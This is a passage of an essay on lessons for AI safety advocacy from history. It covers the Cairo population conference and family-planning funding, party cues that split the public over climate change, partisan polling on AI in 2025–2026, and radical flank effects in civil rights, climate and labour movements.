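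Family Planning 2020, a partnership of donors and governments that began in 2012, is a harder case. Its advocates spoke of rights and empowerment, but its central aim was to add 120 million users of modern contraceptives in the poorest countries. Potts welcomed this as a return to voluntary family planning. Senderowicz and Nandagiri compare it to the old quotas for acceptors. They cite research from one participating country that linked the pursuit of new users to pressure and even coercion. They also cite studies from other participating countries in which health workers were reluctant to remove implants when women asked. A worldwide total is much less dangerous than a quota for each nurse, but managers can easily turn it into one. The studies show that this happened, but they don't show how often.

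Senderowicz and Nandagiri conclude that feminist values and practices are largely absent from mainstream programs. I think that goes too far, since nothing they describe comes close to denying a family electricity or medical care. Cairo also gave critics a standard that governments had accepted. *Incentives and disincentives*, an article on incentive schemes that Gita Sen and Aditi Iyer wrote for an Indian magazine, begins by quoting Cairo's paragraph on coercion. The reform changed what donors and governments could openly defend more than it changed how managers judged their staff.

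### What happened to the money

Potts's main complaint is that the wider goal took money and priority away from family planning. He quotes Dunlop as saying that she and her allies had wanted to redirect "huge streams of money" from contraceptive development to women's other needs. He replies that this funding had never exceeded $15 million a year, while helping women properly would take billions.

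International funding for family planning grew from about $168 million in 1971 to $512 million in 1985, according to *Stall in fertility decline in Eastern African countries*. At Cairo, governments estimated the cost of a broader package that also covered reproductive health, sexually transmitted diseases including HIV, and research. They put it at $18.5 billion a year by 2005, with donors paying a third. *The Birth of Reproductive Health* estimates that donors gave $2.3 billion in 2003, compared with their target of $6.1 billion for 2005.

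The total then rose quickly, to almost $11.4 billion in 2012, according to the UN's population fund, UNFPA (2014). But *Sexual and reproductive health services in universal health coverage* reports that 65% of that year's money went to HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases and only 9% to family planning. That 9% was roughly $1 billion, twice the 1985 figure, but American prices had also more than doubled since then, so the money bought no more than before, for hundreds of millions more women. Things had been worse in the late 2000s, when the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, reported that family planning was getting fewer dollars than in 1995, even before adjusting for inflation.

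Family planning did lose money and priority after Cairo, but it is much less clear that Cairo was the cause. Two months after the conference, Republicans won control of Congress, and they soon cut USAID's family planning budget by 35%. Most of the HIV money was a response to the epidemic, and donors would probably not have spent it on contraceptives otherwise. Potts also blames religious conservatives and tired donors. The wider goal probably did some harm too, because officials could now meet the Cairo commitments without defending contraception in particular.

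The usual reply to Potts is that the old program could not have continued. By 1994 it had helped bring down a government in India and lost much of its American support. Pakistan's new military rulers had suspended their country's program in 1977, and revolutionaries from Iran to Nicaragua had denounced family planning as imperialism. This is a convincing argument for giving up coercion and quotas, but a weaker one for adding half a dozen other health services, since the movement could have kept to contraception and made it strictly voluntary, as Potts had urged since 1969. However, a movement limited to contraception might have struggled to win over the women's groups and Southern governments at Cairo, many of which cared more about the other services.

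An AI safety movement that restated its goal as "responsible AI" would run a similar risk. Its members could work sincerely on jobs, deepfakes and catastrophic risk, and find after 15 years that catastrophic risk received 9% of the money. The Cairo package at least had separate accounts for each part, so people could see what was happening to family planning's funding, even though the accounts did not protect it.

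### Cuts and falling birth rates, 2025–2026

In 2012 USAID supplied 57% of donor money for the Cairo package, so the field depended heavily on American politics. In January 2025 President Trump restored a rule that denies US money to foreign organizations involved in abortion. Under an earlier version of the rule, family planning groups had closed clinics across much of Africa, according to *The impacts of the global gag rule on global health*. By July his administration had closed USAID and canceled most of its family planning work abroad, which Congress had been funding at about $600 million a year.

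*Reproductive health at crossroads*, a review from January 2026, describes disrupted programs and warns that funding cuts lead clinics to close. In Laos, officials and aid workers interviewed for *Lao PDR's achievements in family planning* (November 2026) worried about declining support, particularly from USAID, and had no plan for replacing it. The abuses of the 1970s are at most a distant cause of these cuts. The US administration closed all of USAID, so a narrower goal would hardly have saved its family planning programs.

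The review also warns about pronatalism, the view that governments should get people to have more children. A growing number of countries now worry about low birth rates, and a movement that still aimed to reduce births would have little to offer them. The goal adopted at Cairo applies whether a country has too many people or too few. The paragraph that ruled out coercion also covered schemes to *raise* fertility, though that probably seemed a minor point in 1994.

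## How party messengers divide the public: climate change

On the first Earth Day, Republicans and Democrats from Congress spoke at the same kinds of events. Within forty years, climate change was one of the issues that most divided the two parties. Voters did not start out divided over it, and there is good evidence that party cues, signals from politicians about what to think, did much to divide them. There is less agreement about why politicians started sending those cues.

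### How Congress and the public divided

George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect." As president he signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that cut acid rain by letting power plants trade pollution permits, a scheme the Environmental Defense Fund had helped design. He also signed the first UN climate treaty, in 1992. Later votes went differently:

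| Year | Measure | Vote | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clean Air Act amendments | House 401–25, Senate 89–10 | Large majorities |
| 1993 | Budget bill with a broad energy tax | House 219–213 | None |
| 1997 | Resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously hurt the economy | Senate 95–0 | All who voted |
| 2003 | Limits on greenhouse gases, sponsored by John McCain and Joe Lieberman | Senate 43–55 | Six |
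| 2009 | Cap-and-trade, a limit on total emissions with tradable permits | House 219–212 | Eight |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act, with large clean energy subsidies | House 220–207, Senate 51–50 | None |

The 1993 and 2022 bills also covered taxes and spending unrelated to energy, so the votes on them exaggerate the division over climate. But the League of Conservation Voters, which scores members of Congress on environmental votes alone, found a similar division. The parties' average scores were roughly 20 points apart in the early 1970s, but in 2017 House Democrats averaged 94% and House Republicans 5%.

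The public divided later than Congress. In the General Social Survey, the gap between the parties' supporters on environmental spending stayed modest until the early 1990s and then widened. The division on climate change came later still. When Gallup asked in the late 1990s whether the effects of global warming had already begun, just under half of each party's supporters said yes. By 2021, 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said yes. More of that gap comes from Democrats becoming convinced than from Republicans becoming doubtful.

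### How a party cue works

Politicians moved first, which is what one would expect if voters were taking cues from them. The process usually goes like this:

1. A prominent politician takes a position, perhaps because of personal conviction or because an important group in the party wants it.
2. Reporters cover it. Conflict between parties makes a good story, so they mention the politician's party and call somebody on the other side for a reply.
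3. Voters who know little about the subject infer what people like them are supposed to think. Deborah Guber, in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), describes this as a shortcut that people take especially on issues like climate, where the science is far beyond what most of them can judge. She adds that the cues are often unreliable.
4. Politicians in the other party notice that their own voters have become suspicious, so opposing the policy now helps them win primaries and raise money. Their opposition gives reporters another conflict to cover.

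Voters can follow their own party's politicians or react against the other party's. Because of the second reaction, a movement with a famous champion in one party can lose the other party's voters before any of that party's politicians attack it.

Experiments suggest that people react strongly to endorsements from both their own party and the opposing one. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a harsh welfare plan and told them which party supported it. The students mostly went with their party, even when its supposed plan contradicted their ideology, and they denied that the endorsement had influenced them. In studies of more than 2,000 Americans, published in 2018, Leaf Van Boven and colleagues found that most Republicans accepted that climate change was happening, but that people in both parties favored a carbon tax or a cap-and-trade plan more when their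 own party had proposed it. Stephen Nicholson's 2012 experiments on other issues found that hearing the opposing party's leader endorse a policy pushed people away from it, while an endorsement from their own leader had surprisingly little effect.

### Merkley and Stecula on Democratic cues

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) tested whether Democratic politicians had pushed Republicans toward climate skepticism. It combined nearly 200 opinion polls into yearly (1986–2014) and quarterly (2001–2014) measures of skepticism, then compared these with news coverage from the same years, which had been classified by software. Cues from party politicians, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. Merkley and Stecula's earlier analysis of the coverage had found that Democrats appeared in it more often than Republicans and consistently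 accepted the science, while Republican messages were rarer and for a long time ambiguous. A Republican who followed the news would therefore have learned what Democrats thought about climate change well before learning what Republican leaders thought.

Two trends that move together can have a common cause. For example, the recession that began in late 2007 may have made people less worried about the climate while politicians were arguing about cap-and-trade. To get better evidence of causation, Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They conclude that cues from the opposing party are an important part of the explanation. People who do such jobs are younger and more liberal than Americans overall, so the Republicans among them may be unusual. A bigger problem is that everyone in the experiment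 had already lived through years of partisan argument about climate, so we can't infer from their reactions how a Republican would have reacted to a Democratic senator in 1989.

In the fall of 1997, President Clinton and Vice President Al Gore campaigned for a climate treaty, and industry groups advertised against it. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and his colleagues surveyed Americans before and after this debate. Average opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans ended up further apart.

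*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler 2017) compared conservatives' views on climate change and evolution to test whether a general distrust of scientists explains their climate skepticism. Conservatives who followed the news more were more skeptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their beliefs about evolution. Their views on climate also varied with the amount of partisan rhetoric across years, countries and experimental groups. A general distrust of science would not produce this pattern.

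### Why the politicians split

Party cues explain how a disagreement among politicians reached the public, but not how the politicians came to disagree.

Republican and Democratic voters had begun to diverge on climate change years before Al Gore released the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, and the division kept growing after he had left office. Gore is still the popular explanation for it. He had written a bestseller about the environment in 1992 and defended the Kyoto climate treaty as vice president, so he was the kind of messenger who would be expected to repel Republicans. But he was probably the most visible of many Democratic messengers, and Republicans would have heard from the others without him.

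Most environmentalists prefer to explain the public divide by industry-funded doubt. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on climate denial, Merkley and Stecula argue that there is relatively little evidence that the industry's campaign "directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way." But the industry could still have influenced the public indirectly. A coal company does not need to persuade voters if it can persuade their senator, since Merkley and Stecula's own theory implies that the senator's opinion will soon reach them. Americans for Prosperity, a group founded with money from the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch, got hundreds of officeholders to pledge to oppose climate legislation that raised government revenue. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a huge margin, although he had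 also annoyed voters by supporting the bank bailout.

Conservative think tanks supplied many of the arguments. In a 2008 study, Peter Jacques and colleagues examined 141 English-language books skeptical about environmental problems and linked more than 92% to such think tanks. The timing suggests that the think tanks deepened the division more than they started it. According to Jeffrey Heninger, who studied environmental partisanship for the research group AI Impacts, only one conservative think tank was regularly promoting climate skepticism in 1995. By then every House Republican had already voted against the energy tax.

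The content of the policies must have mattered too, since Reagan-era Republicans were unlikely to welcome a new tax. In a 2014 experiment by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific forecast of warming after reading about free-market solutions, but only 22% did after reading about regulation. People may doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. But this doesn't explain why almost every House Republican voted against cap-and-trade in 2009. It was a market mechanism that a Republican president had used against acid rain, and McCain, the Republican nominee, had run on it in 2008.

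The explanation that fits best is that serious climate policy threatened the profits of large industries, which gave them and their allies a strong reason to recruit politicians. Most of those politicians were Republicans, who already disliked regulation, and the prominence of Democrats such as Gore made it easy for them to justify their position to their voters. This outcome was not inevitable for conservatives in general. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2018) compared 25 countries and found that the link between conservative views and climate skepticism was stronger and more consistent in the United States than in the other 24, and was weak in most of those.

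### Heninger's advice to activists

Heninger thinks environmentalists could have prevented some of this partisanship. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, written partly with AI safety in mind, he argues that it made laws harder to pass without making environmentalism more popular, and left policy to executive orders that changed with each president. He attributes it to particular decisions and alliances, and thinks different decisions could have kept the issue bipartisan, as it was in the 1980s.

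His most important advice is to find allies in both parties. He faults environmentalists for failing to pursue rising Republicans, along with congressional staff and analysts at conservative think tanks, while they worked with Gore. He doesn't blame them for working with Gore, who was committed to their cause and becoming more powerful. He also advises against giving up on one party once a division appears, because the division can always get worse. Gore, for instance, could have made his film with McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger.

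McCain's record suggests this advice is harder to follow than it sounds. He was an ally of environmentalists and sponsored their bill in 2003, but only five other Republicans supported it. By 2010, when he faced a primary challenge from the right, he had stopped defending cap-and-trade. Heninger could fairly reply that one senator is not much of an alliance, and that the time to recruit was the early 1990s. Still, politicians in the other party are useful allies only as long as their own voters tolerate the alliance.

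Heninger's second complaint is about badly designed proposals that lose. The 1993 tax was based on the heat content of fuels, measured in British thermal units (BTU), so it taxed energy in general rather than greenhouse gases. Favored industries also won exemptions. House Democrats took a political risk by voting for the tax, and the Senate then dropped it. Republicans campaigned against it in 1994 and won the House. They had many other issues that year, including health care and gun control, so nobody can say how many seats Democrats lost because of the tax.

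Kyoto is a less clear example. Heninger writes that the entire Senate had already rejected it, but the 95–0 vote set conditions for any agreement five months before negotiators finished the treaty. The treaty failed to meet those conditions, and President Clinton never submitted it, so the Senate never voted on Kyoto itself. Every Democrat who voted in 1997 had supported the conditions, so Kyoto began as something both parties disliked. It became a Democratic cause only because a Democratic administration signed it anyway. This supports Heninger's point about flawed proposals rather well.

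He also warns about mission creep, the addition of goals that have little to do with the original one. More people agree with a group about the environment than agree with it about the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. If 60% of the public took the group's side on each of three unrelated questions, only about 22% would agree with it on all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). In reality, people's opinions on different issues are correlated, so the true number would be higher, but most of those who agreed on all three would then belong to one party, which he wants to avoid. He advises groups to take no public position on most issues. That is hard to reconcile with the request environmental justice activists made in 1990 that environmental groups join a wider struggle.

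He suggests focusing on local issues to get around party lines. Voters have fewer cues to follow about a dam or a smoggy valley than about the global climate, and people who disagree on other issues can end up on the same side. He dates the movement's shift toward climate change to the late 1980s, shortly before the public began to divide. But some problems are not local, and a movement that wanted to limit carbon dioxide would eventually have had to enter national politics.

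This account can be criticized for blaming activists, since fossil fuel companies and conservative politicians chose to make the issue partisan and might have done so whatever the Sierra Club did. Heninger concedes that he leaves out the opponents' choices, which he calls "more blameworthy," and says he concentrates on activists' choices because those are what other activists can control. This is a good answer about blame, but a weaker one about whether better choices would have worked, which depends on how determined the opponents were. The 1990 amendments give Heninger some support, since utilities and coal interests fought hard against acid rain controls and lost under a Republican president. Limits on carbon dioxide threatened a much larger part of the economy, however, so that victory would have been difficult to repeat. AI Impacts also cautions readers against learning too much from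 a single movement, and the same caution could apply to the 1990 amendments.

### Republicans talking to Republicans

If Democratic messengers drive Republicans away, Republican messengers might bring some back. The best test is a field experiment that Matthew Goldberg and colleagues published in 2021. For a month, they showed online videos about climate change to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers were people whom Republicans might trust, including a retired Air Force general, the evangelical climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, and Inglis. According to surveys of 1,600 people, the campaign raised Republicans' acceptance that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful by several percentage points.

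A shift of several points is a good result for a month of advertising, but small next to a gap of more than 50. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found similar results in a 2018 experiment. They had 1,341 people read corrections of false claims about the climate. Corrections from Republicans worked best, presumably because nobody could accuse them of helping their own side, but a large partisan gap remained.

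The change may also fade quickly. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood followed 2,898 people through four rounds of an experiment published in 2022. Reading accurate science coverage made people's beliefs more accurate, but most of the gain soon disappeared, and reading skeptical opinion articles reversed it. The articles did not come specifically from conservative messengers, who might do better. But an advertisement has to compete with what a voter's own politicians say every week, and an experiment that measures opinion right after the last video cannot show whether the advertisement's effect lasts under those conditions.

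### Where the parties' voters stand on AI

Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had been more concerned about AI than Democrats since 2021, but that the two parties were equally concerned in June 2025. The change of president in between may be part of the reason.

Later polls mostly found Democrats more worried. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is especially useful because largely the same people answered the same questions in February–March and again in June–July 2026. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, just as the Trump administration was beginning its attacks on effective altruism. YouGov repeated a question about the speed of AI progress several times before the attacks, and AP-NORC asked a similar one in October, in a poll that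 Fortune described.

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
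| YouGov, July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% |
| *Trump and AI*, Sept. 15–16 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% |
| YouGov, Sept. 18–21 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

The earlier rows make it doubtful that the attacks split the public, although the last two rows alone might suggest that they did. The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too quickly had already fallen ten points between early June and July, and there was already a gap of more than 20 points on regulation in the spring. The October figure for Republicans is a little lower than July's, but it comes from a different pollster with different wording. The September figure sets a higher bar than the others because it excludes Republicans who called the risks "somewhat serious" rather than "very serious."

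The size of the gap also depends heavily on the question. It is small when people choose between safety and innovation. In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. The gap grows when a question involves the government's role or competition with China. Republicans in that poll put a higher priority on competing with China than Democrats did. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a similar result from the September Politico poll. Respondents were divided over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. An opponent of AI regulation who wanted to divide the parties would do better to talk about China than about effective altruism.

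Local opposition to data centers is rising in both parties, as Heninger's advice would lead us to expect. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The increase among Republicans is too large to be explained by sampling error, which could easily explain their shift on regulation from 53% to 58%.

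By February 2026, Democrats had also become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In a CBS News poll, most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, so under a Democratic president this difference could reverse and Republican support for regulation might fall.

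### Did the attacks split the parties?

The available polls do not show that the attacks split voters. Many Republicans had not formed an opinion of Trump's record on AI. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% were unsure. Among the same group, 42% thought he cared more about innovation than safety, and 28% thought the opposite. If more Republicans learn where he stands, they could change their minds about AI or about him. The climate case suggests that most would change their minds about AI.

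Voters had not settled which party to trust on AI either. A Fox News (2026) poll in April had the Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. Rothschild's (2026) *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* reported that Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats, and in October the AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage. Results this inconsistent usually mean that people haven't thought much about the question.

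Politicians are clearly becoming divided, although this started before September. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes a study of 21 Democrats who might run for president. Their mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October, and mentions in press releases nearly tripled, making technology the second most common subject after jobs and the economy. Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation, commissioned the study. The study counted all mentions of technology, many of which were about data centers and phones in schools, so the increase doesn't mean that Democrats had taken up catastrophic risk.

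Republican politicians were divided on AI. Trump embraced the industry, while others distanced themselves from him to varying degrees, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida was among the loudest supporters of state regulation. In climate politics after 2009, by contrast, very few Republican politicians wanted limits on emissions.

Nolan and Forlini report a worry that the attacks on effective altruism could undermine the emerging agreement on AI rules. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, Democrats' enthusiasm for AI rules may be a bigger danger. A Republican voter who has never heard of effective altruism will have heard of Gavin Newsom and Kamala Harris, both of whom have been talking more about AI. AI safety groups can hardly ask Democrats to be quiet about a subject they want Congress to act on, and a party that endorses a demand can also absorb it, as the Democrats did with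 the nuclear freeze. But the groups can choose their speakers, and for the next few years a Republican governor may help them more than another Democratic senator.

A third round of the Annenberg survey would be the best way to find out whether the attacks have had an effect. Because 1,241 people took part in both earlier rounds, researchers could see whether the same Republicans who wanted more regulation in July still do, and whether those who have since heard about the attacks changed their views more than those who have not.

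## Keeping or disowning the founders: radical flank effects

AI safety groups can choose their own speakers but not who else speaks or acts for the same cause. Most large movements have a radical flank, whose goals or methods seem to outsiders much more extreme than those of the rest of the movement. The radical flank effect is the way this flank helps or hurts the moderates' standing. Moderates who expect harm often disown the radicals, which means disowning the movement's founders if the radicals started it.

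### Contrast and association

The sociologist Herbert Haines began to study the effect systematically in the 1980s. His encyclopedia article *Radical Flank Effects* defines radicals by how legitimate their objectives, rhetoric and tactics seem to outside audiences. A group can therefore stop being radical without changing, as the NAACP did when more confrontational civil rights groups appeared.

A radical flank effect is positive when moderates gain support, money or influence because the radicals exist, and negative when they lose it. Psychologists attribute the positive effect to contrast, in which people compare the moderates with the radicals and find them reasonable, which makes it easier to identify with the moderates and then to support them. They attribute the negative effect to association, in which people put both groups in one category and judge the whole category by its worst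 members. Somebody who has just read about activists stoning cars might find a climate petition sensible by comparison, or might decide that climate activists are dangerous. The same person can react in both ways, so a study usually measures only the net effect.

### Who paid for the civil rights movement

Haines tested the idea by collecting the outside income of seven civil rights organizations from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical. The moderates' outside income rose from 1957 and the movement's total rose dramatically in the 1960s, while SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality lost income after 1965. If militancy had caused a white backlash, donors should have abandoned the whole movement. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' income. He also noted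 that the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 met old demands of the moderate groups, and that Congress passed them during a racial crisis.

Haines's data are too weak to fully support his conclusion. Morgan (1990), reviewing Haines's book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, complained that 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing. Haines had no income figures for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, though both are important to his argument. The timing also weakens his case, because the moderates' income began to rise three years before students founded SNCC. Donors may have been responding to the moderates' own court victories, or to pictures of police attacking peaceful marchers.

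Jenkins and Eckert found in a 1986 study, summarized in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizational Issues* (2014), that protest came first and outside money followed. Funders favored the moderate organizations and gave less after 1973, once disruption had declined. This fits Haines's account, but it shows that disruption attracted money, not specifically that radicals did.

### Radical tactics and radical aims

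Historical data can't easily separate the two, because radical groups usually have both unusual aims and unusual methods. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated them in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics independently:

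| | Moderate version | Radical version |
|---|---|---|
| Aims, animal rights | Better conditions on factory farms, less meat | No human use of animals at all |
| Tactics, animal rights | Peaceful marches and teach-ins | Blocking traffic, dousing meat trucks in blood, in some cases advocating violence |
| Aims, climate | Phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years | End all use of fossil fuels within a year |
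| Tactics, climate | Peaceful marches and teach-ins | Damaging company property, throwing stones at employees' cars |

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. Radical aims made almost no difference. The gains did not depend on whether participants were Republicans or Democrats, and support for the wider cause did not fall.

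In these experiments, the result for aims gives little support to some advocates' hope that an extreme demand, such as a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI, will make a modest one look reasonable. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders treat a group's actions as better evidence about it than its carefully worded goals.

The researchers admit that the design favored contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. The moderates also had no opponents trying to tie them to the radicals. Everyone read about another group first, either radical or moderate, so the experiments don't show how people would have responded to the moderates alone.

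The radicals themselves lost about a point of support on the seven-point scale in the first experiment. This agrees with *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which reports six experiments on movements from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six and for its central cause in five.

### Guns and motorways

In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) compared 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all with very large aims such as bringing down a government. They found that campaigns with a simultaneous armed struggle did not win more often than those without one. Armed flanks were associated with lower participation, and participation was the best predictor of success, so the indirect effect was harmful. According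 to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative, flanks that grew out of the nonviolent campaign seemed to reduce its chances of success. Chenoweth and Schock conclude that such campaigns often succeed "despite" violent flanks but seldom because of them.

Participation would suffer because fewer people will join a march that might end in shooting. Parents, for example, wouldn't bring their children. The evidence on nonviolent disruption is more encouraging.

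In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent five days obstructing the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues had advance notice, so they surveyed 1,741 people before the protest and 1,415 of them again afterward. They reported the results in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

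That rise alone is weak evidence, since a UN climate summit was in the news during the same fortnight. The better evidence is that support for Friends of the Earth increased more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points of extra support. Social Change Lab, the research group that ran the surveys, argues that the summit can't explain this, because growing awareness of Just Stop Oil did not go with growing support for climate policies. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because people who followed the news closely that fortnight could have heard more about both organizations, and the survey itself put the two side by side.

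The study's most sobering result is that it found no significant link between awareness of the protests and support for climate policies. If anything, the association was slightly negative. The protests may have won supporters for Friends of the Earth without increasing support for climate policies. There were weak signs that, as people learned about the protests, those who already disliked moderate environmentalists became less supportive of climate policies, while sympathizers became more supportive.

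### Why the results differ

The largest experiment contradicts the others. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment in which 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. A moderate group did not benefit from the extreme protests. Yet Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports an experiment in which extreme protests increased concern about climate change and reduced support only for the activists.

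Several differences between the studies probably matter:

- Violence makes a negative effect more likely. This is the conclusion of a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, which University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* summarizes. The review also found many positive effects, and radicals did not have to be popular to produce them.
- Audiences differ. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, got different results in a British experiment about university catering and an American one about fracking, and the effect varied with readers' sympathy for the cause.
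- Effects fade. Most experiments record a first reaction, while the public hears about the same activists for years.
- Researchers measure different things. A moderate group's popularity, support for a policy and the victory of a campaign can all move in different directions.

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) shows how two of these interact in German news. The study used a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments about Fridays for Future, which mostly holds authorized marches, and Last Generation, which blocked roads. After a month of heavy coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favorable to Fridays for Future than its own coverage would have predicted. So did comments at left-leaning outlets, but comments at right-leaning outlets became less favorable.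 None of the gains lasted over longer periods. People who comment on news sites aren't typical of the public. Still, AI safety should want to avoid an effect that helps on the left and hurts on the right while both parties' voters still favor regulation.

Whether moderates benefit from a radical flank may also depend on what they say about it. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrians, a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals. But the experiment compared distancing with endorsement, so it doesn't show that silence does harm. The moderates in Simpson's experiments said nothing about the radicals and still gained support.

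### The CIO expels its communists

An invented group in an experiment loses nothing by denouncing another invented group. Real moderates may depend on the people they denounce.

In the 1930s the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) unionized the auto, steel and electrical industries, and communists were among its best organizers. When critics asked its president, John L. Lewis, about hiring them, he is said to have replied, "Who gets the bird, the hunter or the dog?" Employing communists became much harder to defend after World War II. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 withdrew the labor board's protection from unions whose officers would not swear they weren't communists. The next year several communist-led unions opposed the Marshall Plan and backed Henry Wallace for president against Harry Truman, the CIO's candidate.

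The CIO expelled two unions in November 1949 and nine more in 1950. Together they had about a million members, roughly a fifth of the CIO's total. One of them, the United Electrical Workers, had been its third-largest union. The disavowal was substantive and required a very large sacrifice.

Those who believed the CIO had broken with communism were mostly people who had something to gain. Truman's Democrats could work with the CIO more comfortably, and the more conservative American Federation of Labor lost one of its main objections to merging with it, which it did in 1955. Opponents of unions were less convinced. Congress did not repeal Taft-Hartley, and in 1958 Senator Barry Goldwater called Walter Reuther a worse menace than anything the Soviet Union might do, although Reuther had pushed hard to expel the communist-led unions.

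The CIO then set up a rival to the United Electrical Workers, and the two unions fought over the same factories for years. The United Electrical Workers lost most of its members. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, a rival CIO union competed for the members of a largely Black tobacco workers' local that belonged to one of the targeted unions. The local then narrowly lost a 1950 vote at R. J. Reynolds, and the plant stayed nonunion. The wider red scare also weakened the links between unions and a civil rights movement that had begun to form in the 1940s.

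The CIO's leaders had better reasons for the expulsions than public relations. Some of the expelled leaders had changed their position on the Second World War whenever Moscow did, which is a real problem in someone who is supposed to represent American workers. But the expulsions punished whole unions for their leaders' loyalties. The sociologists Judith Stepan-Norris and Maurice Zeitlin later found that the communist-led unions had been more democratic than their rivals and had won contracts that gave workers more power on the job. The CIO probably had to do something about the leaders, but it is much less clear that it had to lose the organizers and members too.

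### Muir and Sanger in 2020

Two organizations criticized their founders within a day of each other in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Both founders had been dead for more than fifty years, so neither organization had to remove anyone.

Michael Brune, the Sierra Club's executive director, wrote that John Muir had made derogatory comments about Black and Indigenous people, though his views had evolved. Brune also named early club leaders who had promoted white supremacy or eugenics, and promised to move $5 million into hiring staff of color and environmental justice work.

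Some of the club's leaders rejected Brune's account. In 2021 Aaron Mair, who had been the club's first Black president, published a defense of Muir with two fellow directors. They argued that Brune had misrepresented Muir, and that Muir had come to admire Native peoples and believe in human equality. Brune left that year. The dispute divided the club somewhat, and it is hard to find an outside group that joined because of what Brune wrote about Muir. The signers of the 1990 letter to the big environmental groups had asked for accountability to living people, which an essay about Muir, who died in 1914, could not provide.

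Planned Parenthood of Greater New York took Margaret Sanger's name off its Manhattan clinic, citing her "harmful connections to the eugenics movement." Sanger had opened the country's first birth control clinic in 1916 and later sought eugenicists' support. For years, abortion opponents had used her record to argue that Planned Parenthood targeted Black Americans, and Justice Clarence Thomas discussed her record in a 2019 opinion.

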